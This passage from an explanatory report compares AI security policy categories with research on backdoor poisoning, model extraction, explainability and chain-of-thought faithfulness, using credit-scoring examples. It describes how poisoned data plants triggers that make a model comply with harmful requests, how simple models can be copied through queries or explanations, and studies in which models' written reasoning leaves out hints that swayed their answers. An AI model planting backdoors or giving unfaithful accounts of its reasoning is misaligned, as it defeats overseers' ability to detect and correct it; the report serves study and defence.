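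The result held for other behaviours. In a smaller experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. The researchers also poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

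The experiment has important limits. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, which is small compared with today's leading systems. The researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a raw model into a product, and they say they did not demonstrate a complete attack. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. More complicated behaviour, such as an agent that misuses its tools only in a particular situation, might need more examples.

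An attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters and into the training set. This may be the easier part, since developers collect much of their text from the public web. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 percent of the text taken from Wikipedia. No one has yet shown that 250 such documents could give a commercial model a dangerous backdoor, but developers can no longer rely on the size of their training data for protection.

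### Searching for backdoors

Developers can look for a backdoor in the training data or in the finished model. Before training, a filter can remove strange-looking documents, such as ones that end in gibberish, but a careful attacker would write more natural text. Souly and colleagues also mention research in which a model learned chosen responses to particular prompts even though those responses never appeared in its training text, so filtering alone cannot rule out a backdoor.

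One method searches a trained image classifier for a backdoor's trigger. For each class, it looks for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign almost any image to that class. Making the classifier label every road sign "speed limit" normally takes a large change to the images. If a patch the size of a sticker is enough for one class and no other, someone has probably planted a backdoor there.

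Text is harder to search for triggers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and trying them all at 1,000 per second would take more than 30,000 years. Gradients can narrow the search, but the tester also has to recognise the planted behaviour when it appears, and a slightly higher credit score for certain applicants is much harder to notice than gibberish.

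Ordinary accuracy tests provide almost no evidence about whether a model has a backdoor, because they don't contain the trigger. If 10 of 1,000 models had backdoors, all 1,000 could pass an accuracy test, and the chance that a model which passed has a backdoor would still be 1 percent. A scanner that found 80 percent of backdoors and never raised a false alarm would flag eight models. Two of the remaining 992 would still have backdoors, so the chance would fall to about 0.2 percent. But the 80 percent figure would be measured on backdoors that researchers planted, and an attacker who knew how the scanner worked could choose a different kind.

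Defenders have an advantage against poisoning that they lack against adversarial examples. Souly and colleagues point out that a poisoner moves first, so the defender can then inspect both the data and the model. A developer who keeps the exact training data can search it again whenever a better method appears. A hospital that downloads a free model usually cannot, because many publishers release the parameters without the data.

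### Model extraction and distillation

Model extraction copies a model and leaves the original unchanged. A simple credit model might multiply 20 inputs by 20 weights, add a constant and report the exact score. A competitor can learn the constant by submitting an application with every input set to zero, and the weights by submitting 20 more, each with a single input set to one and the rest set to zero. If the bank's form accepts such applications, the competitor can copy the model perfectly with 21 queries.

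No comparably easy method works on a large neural network, but a competitor can train a second model to imitate it, which is called distillation. The competitor sends many inputs to the original model (the "teacher"), records its outputs and trains the second model (the "student") to reproduce them. A language model's outputs are usually written answers, and the student learns from them as if experts had written them. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run.

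A student model is rarely an exact copy of its teacher model, and it can learn the teacher's mistakes along with its skills. If the teacher's output presents a false date as certain, the student's developer may well train on it as a correct answer. The student's performance alone cannot show how much of its ability came from the teacher, because the developer may also have improved the student's data, design and training.

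TC260's "stealing and tampering" entry is more useful for listing what an intruder might do to a model than for choosing a repair. Tampering changes the parameters, so the owner can restore a clean version. Extraction copies the model without changing it, and the owner can only make the next copy harder to produce, for example by limiting queries, rounding reported scores or closing suspicious accounts. Extraction is an algorithmic security risk because an attacker can use the copy to prepare adversarial inputs, but it is not a model flaw.

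### Can developers patch and catalogue model flaws?

Software companies handle vulnerabilities through a routine that depends on three things. A public catalogue, the CVE list, gives each known vulnerability its own number and records which versions of a product have it. The developer changes the faulty code. Anyone can then check that the old attack no longer works on the new version.

A backdoor comes closest to fitting this routine. A catalogue entry could identify the exact parameter file, the trigger and the resulting behaviour, and a hospital or bank could check whether it uses that file. Fine-tuned copies would be harder to check, because each has different parameters and may no longer respond to the trigger. The surest repair is to train the model again without the poisoned data, which could cost millions for a large language model.

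Other flaws are harder to describe. Kelly and colleagues found that 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant in one family of four spatial questions. The models failed it in 78 of 108 tries but failed the other three only 11 times in total, although the researchers had checked that all four needed the same reasoning. A catalogue could record that question, but a buyer could not tell from the entry which other questions the model would fail. A developer could train the model to answer that question without fixing the underlying weakness. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private, which makes such narrow repairs harder.

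For most flaws, a catalogue would need something other than a list of individual failures:

| Flaw | What an entry could record | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | What the training rewarded and how that differs from the intended use | Change the loss function or the decision threshold |
| Accidental pattern | The pattern and a test that breaks it | Add data in which the pattern does not hold |
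| Distribution shift | The conditions in which performance falls | Retrain on newer data or restrict use |
| Confident false output | The rate on a named test, with the settings | Penalise wrong guesses in training, or check answers against sources |
| Backdoor | The model file, the trigger and the behaviour | Retrain without the poisoned data |

In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues list backdoor poisoning as NISTAML.023. This identifier helps two security teams confirm that they mean the same kind of attack, but it doesn't show which models have a backdoor. The taxonomy has no identifier for a credit model that fails in a recession, because no attacker is involved.

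Repairs can also create new problems, because the same parameters contribute to many behaviours. GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than its predecessor on Artificial Analysis' overall index in November 2026, but 14 points lower on one test of questions about software, because it more often left out key facts. Patches to conventional software can have side effects too, but a programmer can usually see which functions use the changed code. After retraining a model, a developer has to test the whole model again.

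A company can often act faster by changing the system around the model. It can keep cars off freeways, or require a bank employee to approve every payment, without retraining the model. These measures work even when nobody has found the cause of the failure, but they make the model less useful.

Even a well-written catalogue entry can go out of date without notice when the provider runs the model on its own servers. Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2026 and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so Kelly and colleagues had to leave the older model out of their results. A bank whose service used the older model would have received answers from a model with different parameters and different flaws. An entry for such a model therefore needs the exact version and the date of the test, and providers would have to tell customers whenever the parameters or default settings change.

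## Why is an unexplainable decision treated as a security risk?

Policy texts treat unexplainable decisions as a security risk because opacity hides flaws from developers, makes incidents hard to trace and leaves people unable to contest decisions about them. Opacity mainly makes other weaknesses harder to find and repair. It does not itself make a model vulnerable to attack, since attackers can also fool simple models that anyone can read. Several methods now produce explanations, but recent tests have shown that an explanation can sound sensible and still leave out what determined the decision.

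### What the policy texts argue

In 2020 Wei and colleagues called explainability the foundation of AI security because it helps developers diagnose, find and repair a model's internal defects. In the case of the bank branch with the unusually careful loan officer, a reviewer looking at a credit model made of 20 weights in a table can see that the branch's code adds 40 points to a score and ask why. If the model is a large network, the reviewer has to suspect the branch code before they can test it.

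Opacity also makes incidents harder to investigate. This was TC260's main complaint about black-box models in 2024, and Wei and colleagues had already argued that traditional security audits cannot establish what caused an AI incident or who was responsible. Good records solve part of this problem without explaining the model. Wei and colleagues give the example of an Audi A8 with a recorder that logs every handover of control between car and driver and keeps the data for six months. A court can use the log to help decide who was driving, but not to find out why the software misjudged the road.

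People affected by a decision need an explanation to contest it. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant because her credit file lists a debt she has already repaid. She can correct the file only if she learns that the debt mattered. This is one reason EU law gives some people a right to an explanation. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, adds that biases are more likely to go undetected in complex models. It also reports a worry specific to finance. Some banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses, and a supervisor is unlikely to trust a figure that nobody at the bank understands.

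### Huawei's root-cause claim

Huawei's *AI Security White Paper* (2018) calls the lack of explainability "the root cause" of security weaknesses in machine learning. On this view, models are vulnerable to evasion, poisoning and backdoors because they are opaque. Huawei adds that nobody can effectively design a secure model without knowing how it works.

Simple models are the clearest evidence against this claim. The toy road-sign model with 1,000 small weights was completely readable, but an attacker could still fool it with tiny changes. A credit model with 20 weights is equally readable, and a competitor can copy it with 21 queries. Huawei's own paper cites an experiment by Jagielski and colleagues in which attackers poisoned the training data of models that suggested doses of medicine. The models were linear regressions, which are among the easiest to read, yet adding 8 percent malicious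 data changed the suggested dose by 75 percent for half of the patients.

Developers can also secure an opaque model to some extent. They can use randomised smoothing, or a method that Huawei itself describes, in which software proves that no adversarial example exists within a given range of changes. The proof takes a great deal of computing. Both methods cover only certain kinds of attack, but neither requires a person to understand the model.

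Readability does make weaknesses easier to measure. An engineer can calculate in one line how far an attacker could move the toy model's score, but no calculation that short exists for a large network. Huawei's argument is strongest for backdoors, because a neural network has parameters but no source code to inspect. If a dishonest employee planted the phrase "garden studio seven" in the records used to train a small decision tree, the phrase would appear as a branch of the tree. In a network, it would be spread over many parameters, none of which would look suspicious.

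### A risk in itself or a condition?

Imagining an opaque model with no other faults is one way to decide whether opacity is a risk in itself. Developers would have no flaws to find, and investigators would have no incidents to trace. Huawei accepts opacity in machine translation, where a complete black box causes no great problem as long as the translations are good.

If a bank cannot explain why it refused a loan, the applicant does not know what to change before applying again and has only the bank's word that the refusal was fair. The lack of explanation harms her directly, even if the decision was correct. *Interpretability Risks of AI Models in Digital Finance Scenarios* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) treats poor explainability as a source of risk in its own right, with harm to financial stability, social inclusion, legal oversight and technical security. However, most of that harm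 seems to arise only when there is also another problem, such as a hidden bias or an undetected attack.

For security purposes, opacity is better described as a condition that worsens other risks, much as bad lighting in a factory injures nobody by itself but makes every unguarded machine more dangerous. A safety inspector would still list the lighting separately, because somebody has to fix it. Opacity is harder to fix than lighting, since there is no simple way to make the workings of a large network visible, and a bank can never be sure that its opaque model has no other faults.

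### Dividing a score between its causes

Feature attribution estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a result. One common method uses Shapley values, which game theorists use to divide a team's winnings among its members.

Take a credit model with two features, income and debts. The bank refuses anyone who scores below 580. An applicant with a high income and high debts scores 560, and the bank wants to tell her why. It runs the model on four combinations of her figures and those of an average applicant:

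| Income | Debts | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 600 |
| Hers | Average | 680 |
| Average | Hers | 500 |
| Hers | Hers | 560 |

The effect of her income depends on when the bank adds it. Starting from the average applicant, her income raises the score by 80. If the bank puts in her debts first, her income then raises it by only 60. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

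income: ½ × (680 − 600) + ½ × (560 − 500) = +70

debts: ½ × (500 − 600) + ½ × (560 − 680) = −110

The two values add up to −40, the gap between her score and the average applicant's. The bank can tell her that her debts outweighed her income. With 20 features there are more than a million combinations, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of them.

The Shapley values depend on whom the bank compares her with. If it compares her with people who have an average income and debts as high as hers, the starting score is 500. Her income then contributes +60 and her debts contribute nothing, although neither the model nor the decision has changed. Shapley values also don't show exactly how much a change would help her. Her debts contributed −110 in the first comparison, but cutting them to the average would raise her score by 120. To learn how to get the loan, she needs the second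 figure, which the bank can get by running the model again with average debts.

Another method, LIME, creates many slightly altered copies of an application, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear model to the results. The linear model approximates the original only near that one application, and because the alterations are random, a second run may produce different reasons. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that existing techniques can be inaccurate, unstable and misleading. They cite guidance in which the International Association of Insurance Supervisors accepts Shapley values and LIME as aids but suggests considering a simpler model where the risk is high or the tools are inadequate.

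An early test showed why this caution is needed. For images, attribution methods produce a map meant to highlight the pixels that influenced a model's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested these methods by replacing a trained network's parameters with random ones, which destroyed everything it had learned. Accurate maps should have changed completely. Some methods passed the test, but others kept producing much the same map because they were mostly tracing the edges of objects. People had found those maps convincing because the edges looked like sensible reasons for the decision.

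### Readable models and internal features

A model that is readable by design needs no separate explanation. In a decision tree, each path from the root to a leaf is a rule, such as "if debts exceed half of income and the applicant has missed a payment, refuse". The model decides by applying these rules, so the rule that applied is the actual reason for the decision. But a tree with thousands of branches is too large to read in practice, and a simple model may be less accurate. Wei and colleagues also mention compressing a complex model into a simpler one that people can follow. This is riskier than using a simple model directly, because the explanation describes the simpler model while the bank still uses the complex one to make decisions.

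Nobody has built a language model that is readable in this way. Researchers instead study a model's activations, the numbers it calculates between receiving the text and producing the next token. A sparse autoencoder splits these numbers into features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic or concept. Other models are trained to describe activations in ordinary language or answer questions about them. If the bank's language model processed a loan letter, such tools might show that a feature for "divorce" was active when it produced its assessment, but they would not show that the divorce changed the assessment.

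Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether these tools help predict what a model will do. They first collected odd behaviours from ordinary conversations and looked for the causes by editing the prompts. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 tries. A function in the code had inputs misleadingly named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30 tries.

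They then gave AI agents a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of three tools that read activations. None of the tools improved the predictions for either model studied. The tools' output usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated the cause for only 0.6 percent of the edits that did change the behaviour.

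Similar tools had helped in earlier tests, in which researchers trained a model to hide a secret or an odd habit. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted behaviour stands out because it brings in a concept absent from the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is already there. If they are right, tools that read activations could be more useful for finding a backdoor than for explaining an ordinary refusal. Methods that change the activations and observe the effect might do better, but Karvonen and colleagues allowed the agents only to read activations, because changing them comes close to running the experiment whose result the agent was supposed to predict.

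### Does a model's written reasoning reflect its real reasons?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can explain an otherwise opaque decision only if it is faithful to how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three conditions for faithfulness. The reasoning must be sufficient to determine the answer, it must include everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and the model must use it, so that changing the reasoning would change the answer. A model that settles on an answer and then writes a justification fails the last condition, however good the justification is.

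Researchers often test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and look for answers that change to B. The hint must have influenced those answers, so faithful reasoning should mention it. Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

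*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with published parameters. In 41,832 runs using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, a hint changed the answer 10,276 times. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied by type of hint, and averaged 53.9 percent when the hint was a user's suggested answer. A model's training method predicted its faithfulness better than its size did.

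A simple keyword count in the same study found acknowledgements in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. A loan officer who reads only the final answer would miss most of them. The exact rates are uncertain because they depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. When Young applied three classification methods to the same cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

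A model may find it harder to hide an influence that requires a long calculation. It does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it often has to write down intermediate results and read them back. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) compared two kinds of hint on 11 models. The simple hint stated a wrong answer in a tag next to the question. The complex hint gave a rule, such as a piece of arithmetic, that the model had to apply to get the wrong answer. Each model received 60 graduate-level science questions that it could usually answer correctly without a hint.

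Each model's score was how often it chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, minus how often it chose that answer when there was no hint. For simple hints, scores ranged from 3 percentage points for two models to 38 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With complex hints, GPT-5.5's score fell to 5 points, and most models came close to zero. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but it almost always mentioned doing so in its reasoning.

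This is encouraging for anyone who monitors an agent's reasoning for signs of a complicated attack, but less so for credit decisions, because a prejudice about an applicant's district needs no calculation. Models also need written steps for fewer tasks as they improve. Most of the models needed them to multiply large numbers, but Opus 4.8 hardly did. Dhoot and colleagues could not tell whether models ignored complex hints because they failed to decode them or because writing out the steps made them less likely to follow the hints. They also found that models often mentioned hints they could have followed silently, but nothing forces models to do this, so further training could remove the habit.

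Even honest reasoning can be hard to interpret. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured the importance of each step by having a model finish its reasoning 50 times from just before the step and 50 times from just after it. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, and the two remarks looked equally important. The first had no effect on the model's chance of reaching its final answer. The second, which uncovered a wrong sign, raised that chance from about 52 to 94 percent.

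Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out the important reasoning steps from the text alone. The better models were more accurate than a simple baseline but fell well short of what was possible. Training a model for the task helped a lot when the reasoning ended in a wrong answer, but much less when it ended in a right one. The reasoning came from small models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the largest systems. Still, an auditor who reads a long, careful passage about an applicant's income can't assume that it affected the decision.

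### Using explanations to predict decisions

An explanation can be incomplete and still be useful. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. If a model's explanation for diagnosing heart disease is the patient's age, the observer should expect a different answer for a much younger patient.

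They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about health, income, moral dilemmas and other subjects. Five other models acted as observers and predicted each answer with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If observers predict 80 percent of answers correctly without an explanation and 85 percent with one, the score is 0.05/0.20, or 25 percent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 36.5 percent, so their explanations contained some information about how the models decide but left most of the observers' mistakes uncorrected.

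Between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one dilemma, a self-driving car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so the stated principle could not have been its whole reason.

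Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations were more useful than those written by stronger models that had given the same answer. They infer that models have some knowledge of their own workings that outsiders lack. Karvonen and colleagues found no sign of this in a different test. They trained two small models to predict their own behaviour and each other's, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the question remains open.

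A bank might also ask a language model what change to an application would have reversed its decision. This is close to the kind of explanation the EU's top court has suggested. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested such answers from ten models on two language tasks. Larger models were much more likely to propose a change that reversed their own decision. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that users should check these explanations rather than assume they are reliable. The bank can easily do this by making the proposed change and running the model again.

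### Objections to relying on explanations

Explanations can mislead the people who use them. A loan officer given a wrong score with no reasons may look into it, but one given the same score with three plausible reasons may approve it. The tests of written reasoning suggest this danger is real. It is a good argument against untested explanations but a much weaker one against explanations in general, because a bank can use a readable model, whose rules are the actual calculation, or test a stated reason by changing the relevant entry and seeing whether the score changes. Zhang, Yue and colleagues note that explanations can also stop being valid when developers update a model, so the bank would have to repeat these tests after each update.

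Explanations can also help attackers. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the gap between the applicant's figure and the average. If the bank reports exact Shapley values, a competitor can submit two invented applications that differ in every entry. The competitor can then calculate each feature's weight by dividing the difference between its two Shapley values by the difference between its two entries. Copying the 20-weight model would take two explained applications instead of 21 unexplained ones. Attackers who want a loan would also learn which entries to falsify.

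The bank can limit this leak by giving less detail to people who need less. The insurance supervisors' guidance recommends giving auditors and supervisors more technical detail than customers. An applicant can learn that high debts decided the outcome without seeing any of the model's weights. Knowing the reason may also lead her to pay off some debt, which the bank wants. The leak is serious only for application entries that are easy to fake, and a bank that relies on those has a weakness whether or not it explains its decisions.

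The most far-reaching objection is that thorough testing matters more than explanation. Supporters can cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found the causes of behaviours by editing prompts, for one or two dollars per investigation. Tools that read the model's internals added nothing. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, warns that strict rules on explanation would in effect ban the most advanced models and deprive banks of potentially better risk management.

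Testing probably deserves priority where a bank can try many realistic cases and recognise a wrong answer. But testers find only the problems their tests cover, so they can miss a backdoor or a reliance on one branch's code. An explanation can suggest what to test next, even if it is only partly right. A refused applicant also can't learn from an average error rate whether the bank made an error in her case.

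Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose a compromise in which banks may use complex, better-performing models if they assess the risks and add safeguards. The amount of explanation required would depend on the use, so a chatbot for a bank's own staff would need less than a model that decides on loans. For models that calculate a bank's capital, supervisors could limit the kinds of risk the models cover or set a floor under their results. A floor keeps the required capital from falling too far, even if nobody can explain why a model's estimate was so low.

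## Do the policy categories match what researchers measure?

The policy categories only partly match what researchers measure. Researchers can measure how well a model performs on crafted inputs or under changed conditions, and how often a planted backdoor works, but the main frameworks do not set thresholds for these results. Researchers have not agreed on a measure for opaque decisions. The categories also depend on the cause of a failure, which a bank may not know if it cannot explain a decision.

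### One bad loan, four explanations

Suppose a bank's credit model approves a loan it should have refused. The applicant may have crafted the application to raise the score, the economy may have changed since the bank trained the model, or someone may have poisoned the training records. There may also be nobody who can tell why the model approved the loan. Version 2.0 of TC260's framework kept the core of the 2024 list, so both versions share a column in this table.

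| Explanation | TC260, versions 1.0 and 2.0 | EU AI Act | NIST's risk framework | NIST's attack taxonomy | Who must act under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crafted application | Adversarial attack; robustness | Cybersecurity, Article 15(5) | Secure and resilient | Evasion | Provider |
| Changed economy | Robustness | Robustness, Article 15(4) | Valid and reliable; secure and resilient | No entry | Provider |
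| Poisoned records | Data risks | Cybersecurity, Article 15(5) | Secure and resilient | Data poisoning or backdoor poisoning | Provider |
| Nobody can tell | Explainability | Transparency, Articles 13 and 86 | Explainable and interpretable | No entry | Provider (13), deployer (86) |

Of the three frameworks, only the AI Act creates legal duties, and most of its duties for credit scoring start in December 2027. TC260 makes recommendations to developers and service providers, and NIST lets each organisation decide how to assign responsibilities.

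If the bank buys its model instead of building it, the supplier has to build in the protection. Nolte and colleagues point out that Article 15(5) requires only technical solutions from providers to protect against attacks, whereas Article 15(4) also mentions organisational measures. Deployers must take both technical and organisational measures to ensure they follow the system's instructions for use. The distinction matters for crafted applications, because the best protection against them may be a clerk who asks to see payslips.

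Article 86 is unlikely to help with a wrongly approved loan, because the borrower has little reason to ask for an explanation. The bank bears the loss, so it depends on the information the supplier provides under Article 13.

Even "crafted application" covers two things. An invented salary could deceive a human loan officer and would also fool rules written by a person, so under Nolte and colleagues' test it is ordinary fraud, not a weakness specific to AI. But if an applicant discovers that an odd phrase in the loan-purpose field raises the score, the weakness is in the model, because nobody would have written a rule that rewards the phrase.

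### When the bank cannot find the cause

All four loans look the same in the bank's accounts. In each case the borrower stops paying, perhaps a year later. A default does not prove that the model made a mistake. If the bank lends to 1,000 people who each have a 5 percent chance of defaulting, about 50 will default even if every decision was sound. If 80 default, something has almost certainly gone wrong, but nobody can identify the 30 or so loans that the bank should have refused.

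The bank can test each possible cause. It can compare the applications with payslips and tax records to look for false entries. It can check whether defaults have also risen at other lenders, which would suggest a change in the economy. To look for poisoning, it can retrain the model without the suspicious records and see which approvals change. But a bank that bought its model usually lacks the training records, so only the supplier can run this test.

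"Nobody can tell" describes an investigation that has not succeeded or has not started, so it is not a cause like the others. If the bank later finds poisoned records, the loan moves from explainability to data risks in TC260's framework, and from transparency to cybersecurity under the AI Act. Incident counts by category therefore partly reflect how hard people looked for causes.

People who catalogue incidents from news reports know less than the bank does. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and concludes that some uncertainty is unavoidable, including about causes and the systems' technical details. For example, a reporter may learn that a lender made bad loans without seeing its training data.

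### Measures without pass marks

Each explanation for the bad loan corresponds to something researchers try to measure, but some of these measures are much better established than others.

| Policy category | What researchers measure | Is there an agreed measure? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inputs | Robust accuracy | For some image tests, but not for loan applications |
| Changed conditions | Accuracy under shift | Partly; the tester chooses the metric and the new conditions |
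| Poisoning and backdoors | Attack success rate | Only if the tester knows the trigger |
| Prompt injection | Attack success rate | Partly; tests differ in setting and number of attempts |
| Opaque decisions | Faithfulness of explanations | No |
| Model flaws, as a group | No single quantity | No |

None of the frameworks in the comparison sets a threshold for any of these quantities. China's 2025 standard for generative AI has pass marks, but they concern content and refusals. The AI Act's "appropriate level" may change over time. Nolte and colleagues explain that providers must reassess it regularly because risk management under the Act is continuous and the state of the art changes.

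The Act also requires systems to perform "consistently" but does not define the word. Nolte and colleagues suggest variance, which measures how far results spread around their average, as a possible measure. Suppose one credit model is 91, 90, 89 and 90 percent accurate in four successive quarters, and another is 97, 83, 96 and 84 percent accurate. Both average 90 percent, but the second is much less consistent. No rule sets an acceptable level of variation, and some is unavoidable because each quarter brings different applicants.

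For a backdoor, the attack success rate is easy to calculate once someone has found the trigger. If the trigger is the phrase "garden studio seven", the bank could add it to 200 applications that the model refuses. If the model then approves 190 of them, the success rate is 95 percent. Researchers can calculate this rate because they planted the backdoor, but a bank that doesn't know the phrase can't.

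Faithfulness is the least settled of these quantities. Some researchers check whether a model's explanation mentions a planted hint that it used, and others check whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model's next decision. A model could do well on one test and badly on the other. Even within the hint tests, Young's rates depended on how he classified the answers, so a regulator could not set a threshold without first choosing a method.

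### An attack on credit models

Robust accuracy comes from research on images, but researchers have begun to adapt it to lending. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) used nearly 400,000 loans from Lending Club, an American platform. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer to predict which borrowers would repay.

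The simulated attacker could change only entries that an applicant could plausibly manipulate, such as income, existing debts, the purpose of the loan and the postcode. The gradient-based attacks changed only the numerical entries, and two of these attacks could shift each number by up to a tenth of its range in the data. This limit resembles the one for pixels, but here a change within it can be large. If recorded incomes ran from zero to one million dollars, the attack could add 100,000 dollars to an applicant's salary.

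The researchers measured performance with ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen repaid loan above a randomly chosen default. Logistic regression scored 0.904 on ordinary applications and 0.862 under the strongest attacks. The number of loans it predicted would default fell about 7 percent, from 17,232 to 15,947. That is moderate damage, but it could lead a lender to approve more than a thousand extra loans.

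Adversarial training appeared to work extremely well against the attack used in training. The transformer scored 0.980, compared with 0.906 on unaltered applications, but an attack should not make a model better at ranking borrowers. The attack was designed to make future defaulters look like good borrowers, so the alterations themselves probably became a clue to who would default. Reliable borrowers also exaggerate on real applications, which would make the clue less useful.

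The defence transferred well between similar gradient-based attacks but poorly to random corruption of the entries, which also made the models predict more defaults rather than fewer. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced results. Niewzwaag and colleagues conclude that testing a defence against a single attack overstates its real resilience. If a bank reported high robust accuracy for its credit model, a supervisor would therefore still need to know which attack was used, which entries it could change and by how much.

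### Three larger classifications

Other researchers have tried to combine many classifications into one system. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and elsewhere, collected existing lists of AI risks in *The AI Risk Repository*. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) started *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* from their company Eticas's audits of more than 50 AI systems. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) is meant to help companies estimate the financial cost of each threat. The table shows where the four versions of the bad loan would fit best.

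| | Slattery and colleagues | Galdon Clavell and colleagues | Huwyler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 7 domains, 24 subdomains | 10 categories, 70 subcategories | 9 domains, 53 sub-threats |
| Crafted application | Security attacks; lack of robustness | Security and misuse | Adversarial |
| Changed economy | Lack of robustness | Reliability | Drift |
| Poisoned records | Security attacks | Security and misuse | Poisoning |
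| Nobody can tell | Lack of transparency | Transparency and explainability | No domain |
| Reported test of whether different people classify alike | None | None | None |

The March 2026 edition of the MIT repository contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents, which the researchers found by searching academic databases, following citations and asking experts for suggestions. Lack of capability or robustness appears in 56 percent of the documents, attacks on AI systems in 34 percent and opacity in 30 percent. The typical document covers 8 of the repository's 24 subdomains. TC260's 2024 framework covers 15, including all three.

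Slattery and colleagues also sorted the risks by who or what causes them, whether the outcome is intentional, and whether they arise before or after deployment. These distinctions separate the bad loans well. Poisoning and crafted applications are both intentional, but poisoning happens before deployment and a crafted application comes afterwards. Nobody intends the effect of a recession on the model. But for 30 percent of the risks they coded, the intention was unclear from the original documents. One entry reads "Resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift", which combines an attack and an accident in a single risk.

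A single reviewer coded each risk, discussing it with the team where necessary, and had to choose the most relevant subdomain. This can hide other subdomains that the risk also fits. The coding lists no attacks on AI systems for NIST's 2024 profile on generative AI, although information security is one of that profile's 12 risk areas. The reviewer may have put the whole information security entry under cyberattacks carried out with AI. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether outsiders can use their categories reliably.

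Galdon Clavell and colleagues separate attacks from unintended failures because threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. They split a risk in two if auditors would need two methods to test it, and merge risks that auditors would always test together. Their categories are therefore easier to connect to measurements than a list of harms would be.

In its one fully published example, Eticas graded an older model, GPT-4-0314, on whether it would reveal email addresses from its prompt. The model revealed none without encouragement, 51 percent after seeing one example of such a leak and 84 percent after seeing three. It received the lowest grade, E, because the most severe band starts at 60 percent. Averaging the three results would have given 45 percent and hidden how quickly the model's protection failed. The example shows that auditors can turn a risk into a grade, but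 Eticas chose the thresholds itself, calls them a first version and keeps those for other risks private.

The company also mapped its categories to 18 other frameworks by hand, but the results need checking. Its table shows no link between "reliability" and version 2.0 of TC260's framework, although that version lists robustness as a technical risk. A reader who relied on the table could wrongly conclude that China's framework does not cover robustness.

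Huwyler divides the causes most clearly of the three classifications, giving each of the three known causes of the bad loan a separate domain. But a bank that could not find the cause could not classify the loan. The classification fitted all 133 incidents that Huwyler examined from the AI Incident Database, of which 81 were misuse and 36 were unreliable outputs. This is weak evidence that the classification is good, since any set of sufficiently broad categories would cover every incident.

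Huwyler's paper also contradicts itself. Its methods section lists unreliable outputs and bias as the most common failures, but its results rank misuse first and report low counts for bias and drift. Huwyler suggests companies rarely disclose those two problems. A lender that loses money because its model is out of date has little reason to tell the public, so incident databases probably undercount bad loans caused by drift, as in the recession example.

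### Do different people choose the same category?

Other studies have tested whether people classify the same incident alike, usually with a score that corrects for lucky agreement. Cohen's kappa is

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C).

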